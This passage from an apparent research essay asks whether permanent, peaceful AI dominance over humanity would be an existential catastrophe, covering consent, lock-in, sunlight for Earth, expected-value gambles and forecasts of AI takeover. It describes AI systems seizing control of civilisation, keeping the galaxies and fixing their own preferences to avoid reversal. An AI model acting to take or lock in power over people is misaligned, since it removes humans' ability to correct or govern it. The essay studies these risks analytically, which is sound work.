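Chin and colleagues stress that control includes the ability to change goals. Their example is a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport, who can save the holiday by booking a later flight but loses the whole trip if unable or unwilling to change plans. Under peaceful AI dominance, people could change their household plans as often as they liked, but a generation that began to care about the galaxies could do nothing about them.

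This definition is also a reply to part of the argument for handing decisions to better judges. Under it, AIs that gave people everything they wanted would increase human control only if people could still change what they asked for.

The definition doesn't settle whether losing control is bad. Chin and colleagues say that a person can lose control without being harmed, and that being in control doesn't make one's goals good. They also discuss the philosopher Nyholm's argument that self-control is usually good but control over others can amount to slavery. If AIs have interests and make choices of their own, Pettit's account of freedom would protect them too, and a future directed by humans could make humans the masters. Sparrow sees a "profound tension" between the freedom of AIs and our own, and it is hard to see how both could be fully free while either can overrule the other.

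### Can one generation consent for the rest?

Power over others can be legitimate if they agree to it. Bales takes an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the players train and what positions they play. The players have consented, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers, so it would be wrong to say the coach disempowers them.

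Suppose that everyone alive at the time knowingly agreed to peaceful AI dominance. Their position would resemble the players', except that players can leave the team, while people dependent on the AIs could not leave the arrangement. Their descendants would be born into the arrangement without having agreed to it. At 30 years per generation, about 170 million generations could live under it before the Sun died.

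However, earlier generations routinely bind later ones by selling land, draining marshes, drawing borders and signing treaties. Few people think that great-grandchildren can reclaim a farm their family sold at a fair price. If AIs bought their property fairly, or settled stars that nobody owned, they would seem to have as good a title as a human who did the same.

If someone sells a farm, their great-grandchildren can still buy another and vote for a party that promises to tax landowners. But peaceful AI dominance would leave later generations with almost nothing to buy and no vote that could change the rules. Most people think parents may sell their house but have no authority to sell their grandchildren's right to vote. Consent could therefore legitimize the AIs' ownership without legitimizing their political power.

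People's reasons for consenting also matter. A reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a hypothetical person who accepts a century of wealth and power on condition that an AI then takes over their domain and does as it pleases. That person gets the benefits, while people born later bear most of the harm. As more people accept such bargains, others face pressure to do the same, because they need power now to have any later.

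*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a society in which people prefer AIs that flatter them to AIs that tell them the truth, and come to believe that nothing is being lost. They then vote on what happens to the stars, and the minority who still care about the long run are outvoted. The author considers such futures coherent but guesses that, if AIs are technically aligned, all humans being disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AIs. If it did happen, a majority would have agreed to it, but it is doubtful that they would have understood what they were agreeing to.

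Later generations could have grounds for complaint even though they live well and would never have been born without the handover. The non-identity problem arises again here, but it is a weaker objection to this kind of complaint. A child whose enslaved parents met only because of slavery might have a life worth living and would not have existed otherwise, yet the child still has a right to be free. The complaint is about the child's relation to the owner, so it doesn't require a comparison with another life the child could have had. People under AI dominance could make a complaint of the same kind. It would be much weaker, because nobody forces them to work or takes their children away.

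If people lived for thousands of years, many of those who consented would live with the result. That would make their consent more meaningful. But people can change their minds over a few centuries, and many legal systems refuse to enforce a contract to become a slave, even against the person who signed it.

The AIs could ask each new generation whether it wanted the arrangement to continue. This would do much to make their power legitimate, provided they stepped down when people said no. But then the arrangement would not be permanent, and it would no longer be peaceful AI dominance. Christiano's point about preserving options also applies between generations, since a later generation can still hand over control that an earlier one kept.

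### A catastrophe or a wrong of another kind

Losing self-government could make the scenario an existential catastrophe by making people's lives much less valuable, but this requires placing a very high value on self-government. Suppose the future's value has a low ceiling, so that a comfortable, self-governing civilisation around one star would score 80 out of 100, and that the expected value of the future before the handover was 50. If losing self-government halved the civilisation's score to 40, the future would lose 20% of its expected value.

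For the loss to exceed half, the score would have to fall below 25, so self-government would have to account for more than 69% of what made that civilisation good. That share rises to about 94% for a loss of more than 90%. Billions of people have lived under governments they could not influence, and few of us think their lives lost most of their worth because of it.

If value is linear, the home civilisation's score is close to zero whether or not its members govern themselves. Lost freedom is more likely to matter in borderline cases. For example, a future that scores 30 before counting the loss of freedom would fall below 25 if that loss removed slightly more than a sixth of its value.

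One could instead define humanity's potential as its power to choose its own future, as Kulveit and colleagues seem to do. Peaceful AI dominance would then be an existential catastrophe however well the AIs behaved. But a handover that people chose freely, understood fully and never regretted would also be one, since it would end their power to choose. Someone who gives up other careers to become a doctor has used their power to choose, and we don't usually say they have lost their potential. A definition based on choice would need a way to separate using up an option from having it taken away, which is difficult for a species whose members keep being replaced.

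The freedom objection makes most sense as a claim about a political wrong. Colonial governments sometimes built railways and hospitals, but the people they ruled still had a right to govern themselves. Colonial rule could be condemned without showing that it had destroyed most of the value of the future. If AIs ruled people who had not agreed to it, or whose ancestors had agreed on their behalf, the wrong would be similar, though it would affect far more people and treat them more gently. That could be reason enough to refuse the arrangement, even for someone who thinks it would not be an existential catastrophe.

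## Whether the safety and the loss would both be permanent

Colonial rule usually ended within a few centuries, but peaceful AI dominance is assumed to be permanent. People stay safe for as long as humanity lasts, and they never regain the universe or their say over it. Either assumption could be wrong. If people did not stay safe, the outcome would fall short even by the standards of those who care only about people's welfare. If the loss could be reversed, it might not be an existential catastrophe.

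### What it costs to spare Earth

One argument that people would stay safe is that they take up so little room. Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and orbits at a distance d of about 150 billion metres from the Sun. The share of sunlight it intercepts is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of its light. Keeping people alive would take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

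Yudkowsky disputes this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2024. He compares the AIs to the businessman Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give that away, but he won't send someone $77 just because they ask, and being able to afford it matters only if he wants to do it. AIs with no interest in people would have slightly less energy for their own projects if they left the gap, and would get nothing in return.

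People might hope to pay for their sunlight, because economists have shown that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50 without trade. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

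But this arithmetic assumes that both countries continue to exist. After cars arrived, some horses were no longer worth feeding, and their owners sent them to the glue factory. Humans would likewise be worth supporting economically only if they could use Earth's sunlight to make something that AIs valued more than anything the AIs could make with the same light, and it would be surprising if they could.

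Yudkowsky was writing about AIs that do not care about people. In peaceful AI dominance, the AIs treat people well, so they must have some motive to do so or be constrained to. His argument still matters here because it shows that people would not be safe just because treating them well would take little from the AIs. People would be safe only while the motive or the constraint lasted.

Sparing Earth could also delay the AIs' expansion. Readers of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* objected that a superintelligence in a hurry might want to turn Earth's biosphere into computers. Ord estimates that about three galaxies move out of reach each year. A one-year delay would therefore lose the AIs some 3 × 10^11 stars, whereas the sunlight reaching Earth is less than a billionth of one star's output. Those lost stars would still be only one part in 5 billion of everything within reach. The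 loss might matter a great deal to an AI whose goals were linear in resources, but hardly at all to one that cared about the percentage lost. The incentive to use Earth would be strongest at the start and would mostly disappear once the AIs had settled elsewhere.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Nesov accepts that the AIs would need a motive, but thinks the slight concern for humanity they might learn from human data would be enough. When a reader raised the Arnault comparison, he replied that billionaires face far more worthy causes than they could fund. Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77. But there is only one humanity, and it would be a conspicuous part of the AIs' world, which they would have enough resources to preserve. Another reader noted that people spend something on endangered species and historical relics, and that a similar fraction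 of the AIs' resources would keep humanity alive. The first reader was not reassured, because people have also let many species die out and treated indigenous peoples badly, and AIs that learned from human data might learn that too.

The amount of concern could be extremely small. The online comment *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* points out that a trillionth of the 4 × 10^20 stars in the cosmic endowment is 400 million stars, far more than the single star that humans might keep in this scenario. But someone in the same exchange puts the chance that AI kills us at 50%, mainly for reasons other than indifference. AIs that cared a little might fail to coordinate, preserving people might take more resources than expected, or some AIs might feel something like spite.

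Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that cared a little about humans would probably care in the wrong way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that even people who love nature might edit out parasites and child-killing mosquitoes if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to edit them. If it had a faint wish for free people to get what they want, it might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them. They offer these as illustrations and do not expect any particular one to happen.

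Their argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI that cares about people would necessarily treat them well. It is less convincing as evidence that the right kind of concern is rare, because AIs learn from an enormous record of what people like and dislike being done to them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a lucky outcome, with happy humans in a "terrarium", would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

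AIs' concern for humans could also fade, even if it was right at first. Competition is one possible cause, because AIs that spend nothing on humans have more left for growth, but the advantage would be tiny. If one group of AIs spent a billionth of its income on people, and so grew a billionth more slowly than a rival group, it would be only about one part in ten million behind after both had grown by a factor of 10^40. Concern could also change by accident, and competition would not prevent that. Yudkowsky describes one way this might happen, in which an easygoing AI decides that the easiest course is to build a successor that is not easygoing.

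### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and motivated armies encouraged governments to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

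AI workers, soldiers and officials would remove a government's dependence on its citizens. The closest existing comparison is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and has less reason to listen to anyone else. Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway has remained democratic, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

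Sharing the AIs' wealth would keep people fed, but it would not restore their leverage. If the state supported everyone from taxes on AI companies, people would depend on a state that did not need them. Kulveit and colleagues describe how "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich, could give way to "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen even if no AI wished anyone harm. AIs might outbid people for land and energy. Suppliers of human necessities might close because their customers had become such a small part of the market, even while virtual entertainment stayed cheap.

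Nesov expects AIs to have no use for people and concludes that AIs will not exploit them. Kulveit and colleagues start from much the same expectation and conclude that institutions will stop serving people. Both could be right, because AIs with no reason to exploit people would also have no selfish reason to help if people's food supply began to fail. People would have to rely on the AIs' concern for them, or on rules the AIs could not break, for everything that mutual need provides now.

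### How a small yearly risk compounds

Even very reliable protection might not last. If people have a 0.1% chance of losing it each year, the chance that they still have it after 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

| Yearly chance of losing protection | Still protected after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0 |
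| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

The yearly risk of people losing their protection would have to average about one in 7 billion for them to have an even chance of staying protected until the Sun dies in about five billion years.

This should worry anyone who approves of the scenario because it keeps people secure. In Bostrom's model, people who face a 0.07% yearly risk of death live about 1,400 years on average. If losing protection means death, an added 0.1% yearly risk of losing it cuts that to about 590 years. For someone alive today, 590 years is still far better than 40. But protection would last only 1,000 years on average, or about 33 generations, and the Sun could outlast 170 million generations. On a person-affecting view, the people alive when protection failed would count as much as anyone else, and they would be unable to defend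 themselves.

A human-directed future would have dangers too, and might well have more at first. Its advantage is that people could repair some failures. If protection had the same 0.1% chance of failing each year, but people recovered from nine in ten failures, they would have a 90% chance of avoiding permanent failure for 1,000 years. But if human recklessness raised the yearly chance of failure to 2%, the same recovery rate would leave them with only a 14% chance, and they would be safer under the AIs.

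The table assumes that the risk never changes, which may be too pessimistic. If the risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, people would have about an 87% chance of never losing protection. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, gives reasons to expect the risk to fall. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything, new technology can no longer destabilise it. Digital minds need not age or die, so they don't have to hand power to a new generation with different values.

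MacAskill also describes how the dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put that AI in charge of the police and the army. It would store copies of the AI in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted, much like bringing back the founders of the United States to ask what they meant.

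A constitution of this kind could guarantee people their sunlight for billions of years, if the builders of the enforcing AI gave it the right goal. It could also guarantee the AIs' ownership of everything else for as long.

### What would make the loss permanent

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. To have meaningful influence, people need institutions through which they can shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules that AIs work under, but they don't need to supervise every machine. Depending on AIs, or delegating to them for a time, is not enough to count as permanent disempowerment.

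How much influence people have now is also a separate question from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Even people who still hold elections might be about to lose their last chance to keep their influence, and people with almost none might have an excellent chance of regaining it. We can't infer permanence from the passage of time either. If humans had been confined to one star for 10,000 years, we would still need to explain why they could never leave.

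Under peaceful AI dominance, people could not recover the galaxies through purchases, revolts or elections. They could only hope that the AIs would change their minds. If the AIs reliably returned a galaxy whenever people gave good reasons, people would have a realistic way to recover galaxies, and arguably some influence already. If the AIs could return galaxies but never would, the loss would be permanent in practice. MacAskill treats cases in which the powerful could change course but won't as central examples of lock-in. He favours a definition on which a feature of the future becomes locked in when a previously open question about it becomes much less uncertain. On that definition, lock-in is a matter of degree, and the AIs' ownership of the stars could become locked in before any spacecraft reached one.

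### When the division of space becomes irreversible

The first division of space might also be nearly permanent. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that a star system would be much easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to aim at targets light years away, while the defender could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever settled a star first might hold it indefinitely, even against a far richer rival. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* says that owners might later sell or give away some star systems, but that the final division would probably still depend heavily on the first.

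If so, the AIs' launch of their probes could matter more than their arrival. Human probes that left a year later at the same speed would arrive everywhere a year after the AIs' probes. If the AIs' probes travelled at 99% of the speed of light, a recall order sent by radio one year after launch would still reach them 99 years later, ignoring the expansion of space. So in practice, humans could reverse the launch only if the AIs were willing to obey such an order.

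The loss would become permanent for political and military reasons long before the expansion of space made it so. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, about 3 billion of the original 20 billion galaxies would be out of reach after a billion years. People who regained control then could still reach the rest, although the AIs would have used up some of the energy in them.

AIs might return a share of the galaxies if further reflection led them to care about people much more than slightly. But MacAskill notes that digital minds may be able to choose their own preferences precisely, and that a preference can include the wish to keep that preference. AIs that decided to keep the galaxies could therefore make sure they never changed their minds.

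### How a chance of recovery reduces the loss

If AIs took nearly everything and returned it 10,000 years later, this would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because humanity's potential would not have been permanently destroyed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define the term by lost expected value. They would say that the takeover was a catastrophe if recovery had seemed unlikely, and that a eucatastrophe later made up for it.

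The size of the loss then depends on how likely recovery is and how much the AIs would give back. Suppose the future was worth 50 points before the AIs took over, humans would achieve 100 with the whole endowment, value is linear in resources, and the AIs achieve nothing with what they keep. If they return a fraction f with probability p, the expected value is 100 × p × f. The loss exceeds half if p × f is below a quarter, and exceeds 90% if p × f is below one in twenty. With a 40% chance of recovery, the loss would be 20% if the AIs returned everything and 92% if they returned a tenth.

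People would also have to survive until the AIs changed their minds. If both yearly chances stay constant, and losing protection ends any hope of recovery, the chance of recovery depends only on their ratio. Say people have a 0.1% chance each year of losing protection and a 0.01% chance of getting everything back. The chance that recovery comes first is 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9%, so the loss is 82%. If the two figures were swapped, the chance would be 91%, and the future would be worth more than before the AIs took over. Recovery could therefore be likely even if its yearly chance was very small, as long as the yearly chance of losing protection was smaller. But the two chances may not be independent, because a constitution that protected people almost perfectly might also make the AIs almost certain to keep the galaxies.

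## How the classification changes choices and forecasts

How much humanity would lose under peaceful AI dominance matters most to people who could still choose something else. Suppose they can either have peaceful AI dominance for certain or take a gamble that leads to a human-directed future with probability p and otherwise kills everyone. The worse they think peaceful AI dominance is, the lower the p they should accept.

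### A gamble with everyone's life

Let extinction be worth 0, the human-directed future 100, and peaceful AI dominance D. A gamble that leads to the human-directed future with probability p, and to extinction otherwise, has an expected value of 100p, so it is better than peaceful AI dominance whenever p is greater than D/100.

If value is linear and the AIs would realise 5% of the best value, D is 5 and the gamble is better once p exceeds 5%. If value is bounded and the comfortable outcome is worth half the maximum, p must exceed 50%. For someone who cares only about the security of people alive today, the two outcomes in which people survive are almost equally good, so p must be close to 100%. For example, if a human-directed future would make their lives only 1% better, p would have to exceed about 99%.

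| View | D | p = 10% | p = 60% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value, AIs realise 5% | 5 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Bounded value, comfort worth half the maximum | 50 | Refuse | Gamble | Gamble |
| Security of people alive today | 99 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The linear threshold assumes that humans would make the best possible use of the universe. If they realised only 20% of the best possible value, p would have to exceed 25%. If they realised less than the 5% that the AIs would, no gamble would be worth taking.

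It also assumes that nothing of value follows extinction. But if the gamble fails because AIs kill everyone, those AIs might use the galaxies much as they would have anyway. On the linear view, losing the gamble would then be worth about 5, the same as declining it, because people around one star add almost nothing to the total. Even a tiny chance of a human-directed future would justify the risk.

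Anyone who funds AI safety work faces a milder version of this choice. Suppose one project would make AIs slightly kinder, moving five percentage points of probability from extinction to peaceful AI dominance. Another would help people keep control, moving five points from peaceful AI dominance to a human-directed future. If D is 5, the kindness project adds 0.25 points of expected value and the control project adds 4.75, or 19 times as much. If D is 50, the two projects add the same amount. If D is 99, the kindness project adds 99 times as much as the control project.

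### Risking everyone for distant galaxies

If p is 6%, someone who follows the linear view should accept a 94% chance that eight billion people die, even though all of them could have lived in comfort. The patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison would die without the operation, whereas the people in this example are well. Many will conclude that something is wrong with the linear view, or with the idea that people should always choose the option with the highest expected value.

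The linear view seldom favours gambling now if people can wait. At Ord's rate of loss, a century's delay would put about one in 50 million of the reachable galaxies out of range. If a century of careful work could raise p from 6% to 7%, waiting would be far better on this view. This makes the view less reckless in practice, unless the choice really is now or never.

Moral uncertainty can be another reason for caution. Someone who finds all three views in the table equally plausible could average the values of D to get about 51, and refuse the gamble unless p exceeds 51%. But if a human-directed future is worth a thousand times more on the linear view than on the others, the average falls to about 5 and this reason for extra caution disappears.

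In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi compare several ways to put moral views on a common scale. One is to assume that the difference between the best possible outcome and an outcome with no value is the same size on every view. Another is to assume that something ordinary, such as stubbing a toe, is equally bad on every view. The second method can give far more weight to views on which the best futures are enormously valuable, but they warn that it is hard to know how extreme a view to consider. Someone who gives extra weight to a view on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than typical uses should also consider views on which it is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. Unless their confidence in these views falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme view they can think of will determine their choice.

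Someone who believes in rights can accept that the gamble has the higher expected value and still say that nobody may take it, because the people who would die have not agreed to the risk. The right not to be exposed to such risks can't be absolute, since every driver imposes some risk of death on strangers, but a 94% risk is far beyond any limit that people accept. The same reasoning counts against gambling at p = 60%, which the bounded view in the table recommends. Imposing peaceful AI dominance on people who object would also wrong them, though ruling them kindly is a lesser wrong than killing them.

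People with different views could also compromise, for example by refusing the gamble and bargaining with the AIs for a larger share. The 0.01% share that Shulman and Bostrom discuss would satisfy most people's wishes for themselves. But it would add only about 0.01 points for someone with a linear view, so the person most tempted to gamble has the least reason to accept the bargain. A compromise that keeps the decision open for longer is more promising, because people with linear values would lose very little and everyone else would be spared the risk.

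### Bostrom's Maxipok rule

So far the label "existential catastrophe" has made no difference, because the values alone determined the answer. But the label matters a great deal to anyone who follows Maxipok, a rule Bostrom proposed. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

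Someone following Maxipok should never gamble if peaceful AI dominance is OK, because choosing it guarantees an OK outcome. If it is an existential catastrophe, choosing it guarantees failure, so they should take any gamble with p above zero.

With the 50% threshold and an expected value of 50, peaceful AI dominance is OK if it scores 26 and a catastrophe if it scores 24. If we compare expected values, a drop from 26 to 24 lowers the p required to justify gambling from 26% to 24%. Under Maxipok, the same drop changes the advice from never gambling to gambling at almost any odds.

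Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a few bad results do not refute it, but they suggest that people should not use it for outcomes near the boundary. Peaceful AI dominance may well be one such outcome.

MacAskill and Assadi criticise Maxipok with an example about terrorism in which advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government could reduce that risk to zero, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. Someone following Maxipok should support the government, although it makes the future worse in expectation.

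To show what the rule leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi split an action's value into two parts:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x stands for taking the action, and b for a baseline in which the person does nothing useful. The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

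If the future without the world government is worth 100 when people survive, the government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1. Its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Overall, the government lowers expected value by 4 points.

Applying the formula to peaceful AI dominance shows how much depends on whether it is labelled an existential catastrophe. Suppose that extinction currently has a 20% chance and a value of 0, peaceful AI dominance a 60% chance and a value of 5, and a human-directed future a 20% chance and a value of 100. A policy that moves ten percentage points from peaceful AI dominance to the human-directed future raises expected value from 23 to 32.5.

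| How we classify peaceful AI dominance | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an existential catastrophe | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| An existential catastrophe | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The policy is equally good whatever we call the outcome it prevents, but someone looking only for existential impact would ignore it in the first row and make it a priority in the second. The second total is slightly too high because the formula assigns every catastrophe a value of zero, while peaceful AI dominance is worth 5 in this example. If dominance were worth 30, the policy would add 7 points, but the formula would still give 10.

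### Whether a graded scale would be enough

Bostrom focused on existential catastrophes because he thought likely futures might divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He also suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would approach the best possible one over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would probably go on to achieve about 90%.

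If he is right, a score of 5 would probably not last. AIs that used a twentieth of the universe well would eventually use nearly all of it well, and peaceful AI dominance would be either excellent or almost worthless. The label would then be useful, because few cases would fall near the boundary.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. They imagine an immortal dictator who discovers what is morally valuable and does not care, or who avoids arguments that might change his mind. AIs could do the same. The galaxies might also be divided among many groups of AIs, only some of which would use them well. The future could then have almost any value, depending on how large a share went to the groups that used it well.

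MacAskill and Assadi reject another argument for focusing on extinction, that the effects of everything else fade in the long run. They reply that some effects could last, because AIs could enforce laws indefinitely and the first division of space could persist. Even if everything else did fade, they argue, this would justify only the narrower rule of maximising the chance that the civilisation humans began will survive. By that rule, peaceful AI dominance would be just as good as a human-directed future, and so would a future in which AIs killed everyone and carried on without us.

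In place of Maxipok, they recommend working on "grand challenges", events that could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth depending on how people handle them. The transition to peaceful AI dominance would qualify on almost every view discussed so far, including many on which it is not an existential catastrophe. Someone who values the outcome at 40 and someone who values it at 4 could therefore agree that the transition deserves attention.

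A graded scale also avoids confusion about where the boundary lies. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, describes an existential catastrophe as making the future "roughly as bad as human extinction". A future that scores 20 when people could have expected 50 is an existential catastrophe under the 50% threshold, but it is clearly not as bad as extinction.

The label still has some uses. Governments that disagree about what a good future looks like may find it easier to agree on a short list of outcomes to prevent than on a score for every possible future. Peaceful AI dominance is a poor candidate for that list, though, because people disagree so much about how bad it would be. Calling an outcome "existential" also makes clear that a mistake could not be corrected later, which a single score may not show. No scale of outcomes measures whether anyone consented, so someone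 who objects to AI rule as a political wrong would have to say so separately.

### What forecasts of AI risk include

Forecasters often give a single number for the risk from AI, but they may be counting different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Of these, only permanent disempowerment clearly covers peaceful AI dominance.

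Surveys of AI researchers have often combined extinction with disempowerment. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

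Those figures don't show how much of the probability was for deaths. A researcher who expected peaceful AI dominance might have included it because humans would permanently lose power. Another might have left it out because a comfortable life did not seem "similarly severe" to extinction. A third might not have considered it disempowerment if the AIs still pursued what people would want on reflection.

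The same survey included other questions about very bad outcomes. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as serious as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 question on which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction only as an example. Peaceful AI dominance could be extremely bad to someone with a linear view and very good to someone concerned with people's security.

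A newer study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the question about extinction or disempowerment. The models' estimate was higher than the researchers' median, but it still combines two outcomes that many people would value very differently.

Estimates also depend on who answers. Audience members at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the 2023 question, and their mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, the wording was slightly different, and more than two years of rapid AI progress had passed. It would be wrong to attribute the whole difference from the 2023 result to any one of these factors.

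Other forecasts count only deaths. In May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, for Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues reported an earlier forecasting tournament that also measured catastrophe by deaths.

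Forecasts that count deaths are easier to check, but they leave out peaceful AI dominance. If AIs took over every galaxy and nobody died, a forecast of a 0% chance of catastrophe would have been exactly right. Forecasts of deaths can also be higher than forecasts that include disempowerment. The 10% forecast is higher than the researchers' 5%, but it covers a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is far short of extinction, and it assumes rapid progress.

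In 2023, Christiano defined an AI takeover as an outcome in which AIs govern the world and people have failed to build AIs that share their values or care a lot about helping them. He said such a takeover need not involve deaths and might not even lead to a terrible future.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate in 2023 | Would peaceful AI dominance count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | Yes, unless the AIs share human values or care a lot about helping people |
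| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | No |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | Only if the lost future matters enough |

A newspaper could have reported any of these figures as Christiano's estimate of the risk from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46% in a discussion that begins with researchers' estimates of extinction risk. That figure is more than twice the probability he gives to most people dying.

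He also put the chance that most people would die because of a takeover at 11%, so by his estimates, a takeover would leave most people alive about half the time. Only some of those cases would be peaceful, since AIs could seize power by force without killing most people. Christiano said his figures were best guesses and joked that they had half a significant figure, so we can't use them to estimate the chance of a peaceful outcome with any confidence.

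His concern has since become more urgent. In the first of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *Driverless* (Wells 2026). He meant that AIs pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that nobody could stop them. If development continues as fast as possible, he considers this "something like a coin flip". In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), a podcast published later that month, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI board he had just joined.

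The coin-flip estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 22%, because the 22% allowed for efforts to prevent a takeover and covered a longer period, while the new estimate assumes that development goes ahead at full speed. The 2026 definition fits peaceful AI dominance even better than the older one, because it applies no matter how kind the AIs are. Christiano thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but that it would end human sovereignty and self-determination even if nobody died. Someone who rejects that judgement could accept his forecast but find it much less alarming.

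### What AI companies say about losing control

OpenAI's recent position on loss of control does not depend on people being harmed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that AI should maximise human empowerment and that people should stay in control. They therefore want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under their proposal, AI companies would agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

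*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They also warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Good treatment by AIs would evidently not be enough for them. Earlier in November, Altman had said that control could pass to AI by accident or design, and that he and Brockman agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). So he objected to deliberate handovers as well as gradual ones.

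But Altman and Brockman compare losing control with never building superintelligence, not with extinction. Someone who agrees with them could still choose peaceful AI dominance over a gamble that might kill everyone. Their appeal to agency, freedom and control is also closer to the argument about self-government than to the argument from lost potential. On a linear view, never building superintelligence could be an enormous loss if people could not settle the galaxies without it.

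Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a different reason for protecting human control. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to give the highest general priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". Its reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have harmful values or mistaken beliefs that people need to find and correct. It does not treat being open to oversight as more important than being good.

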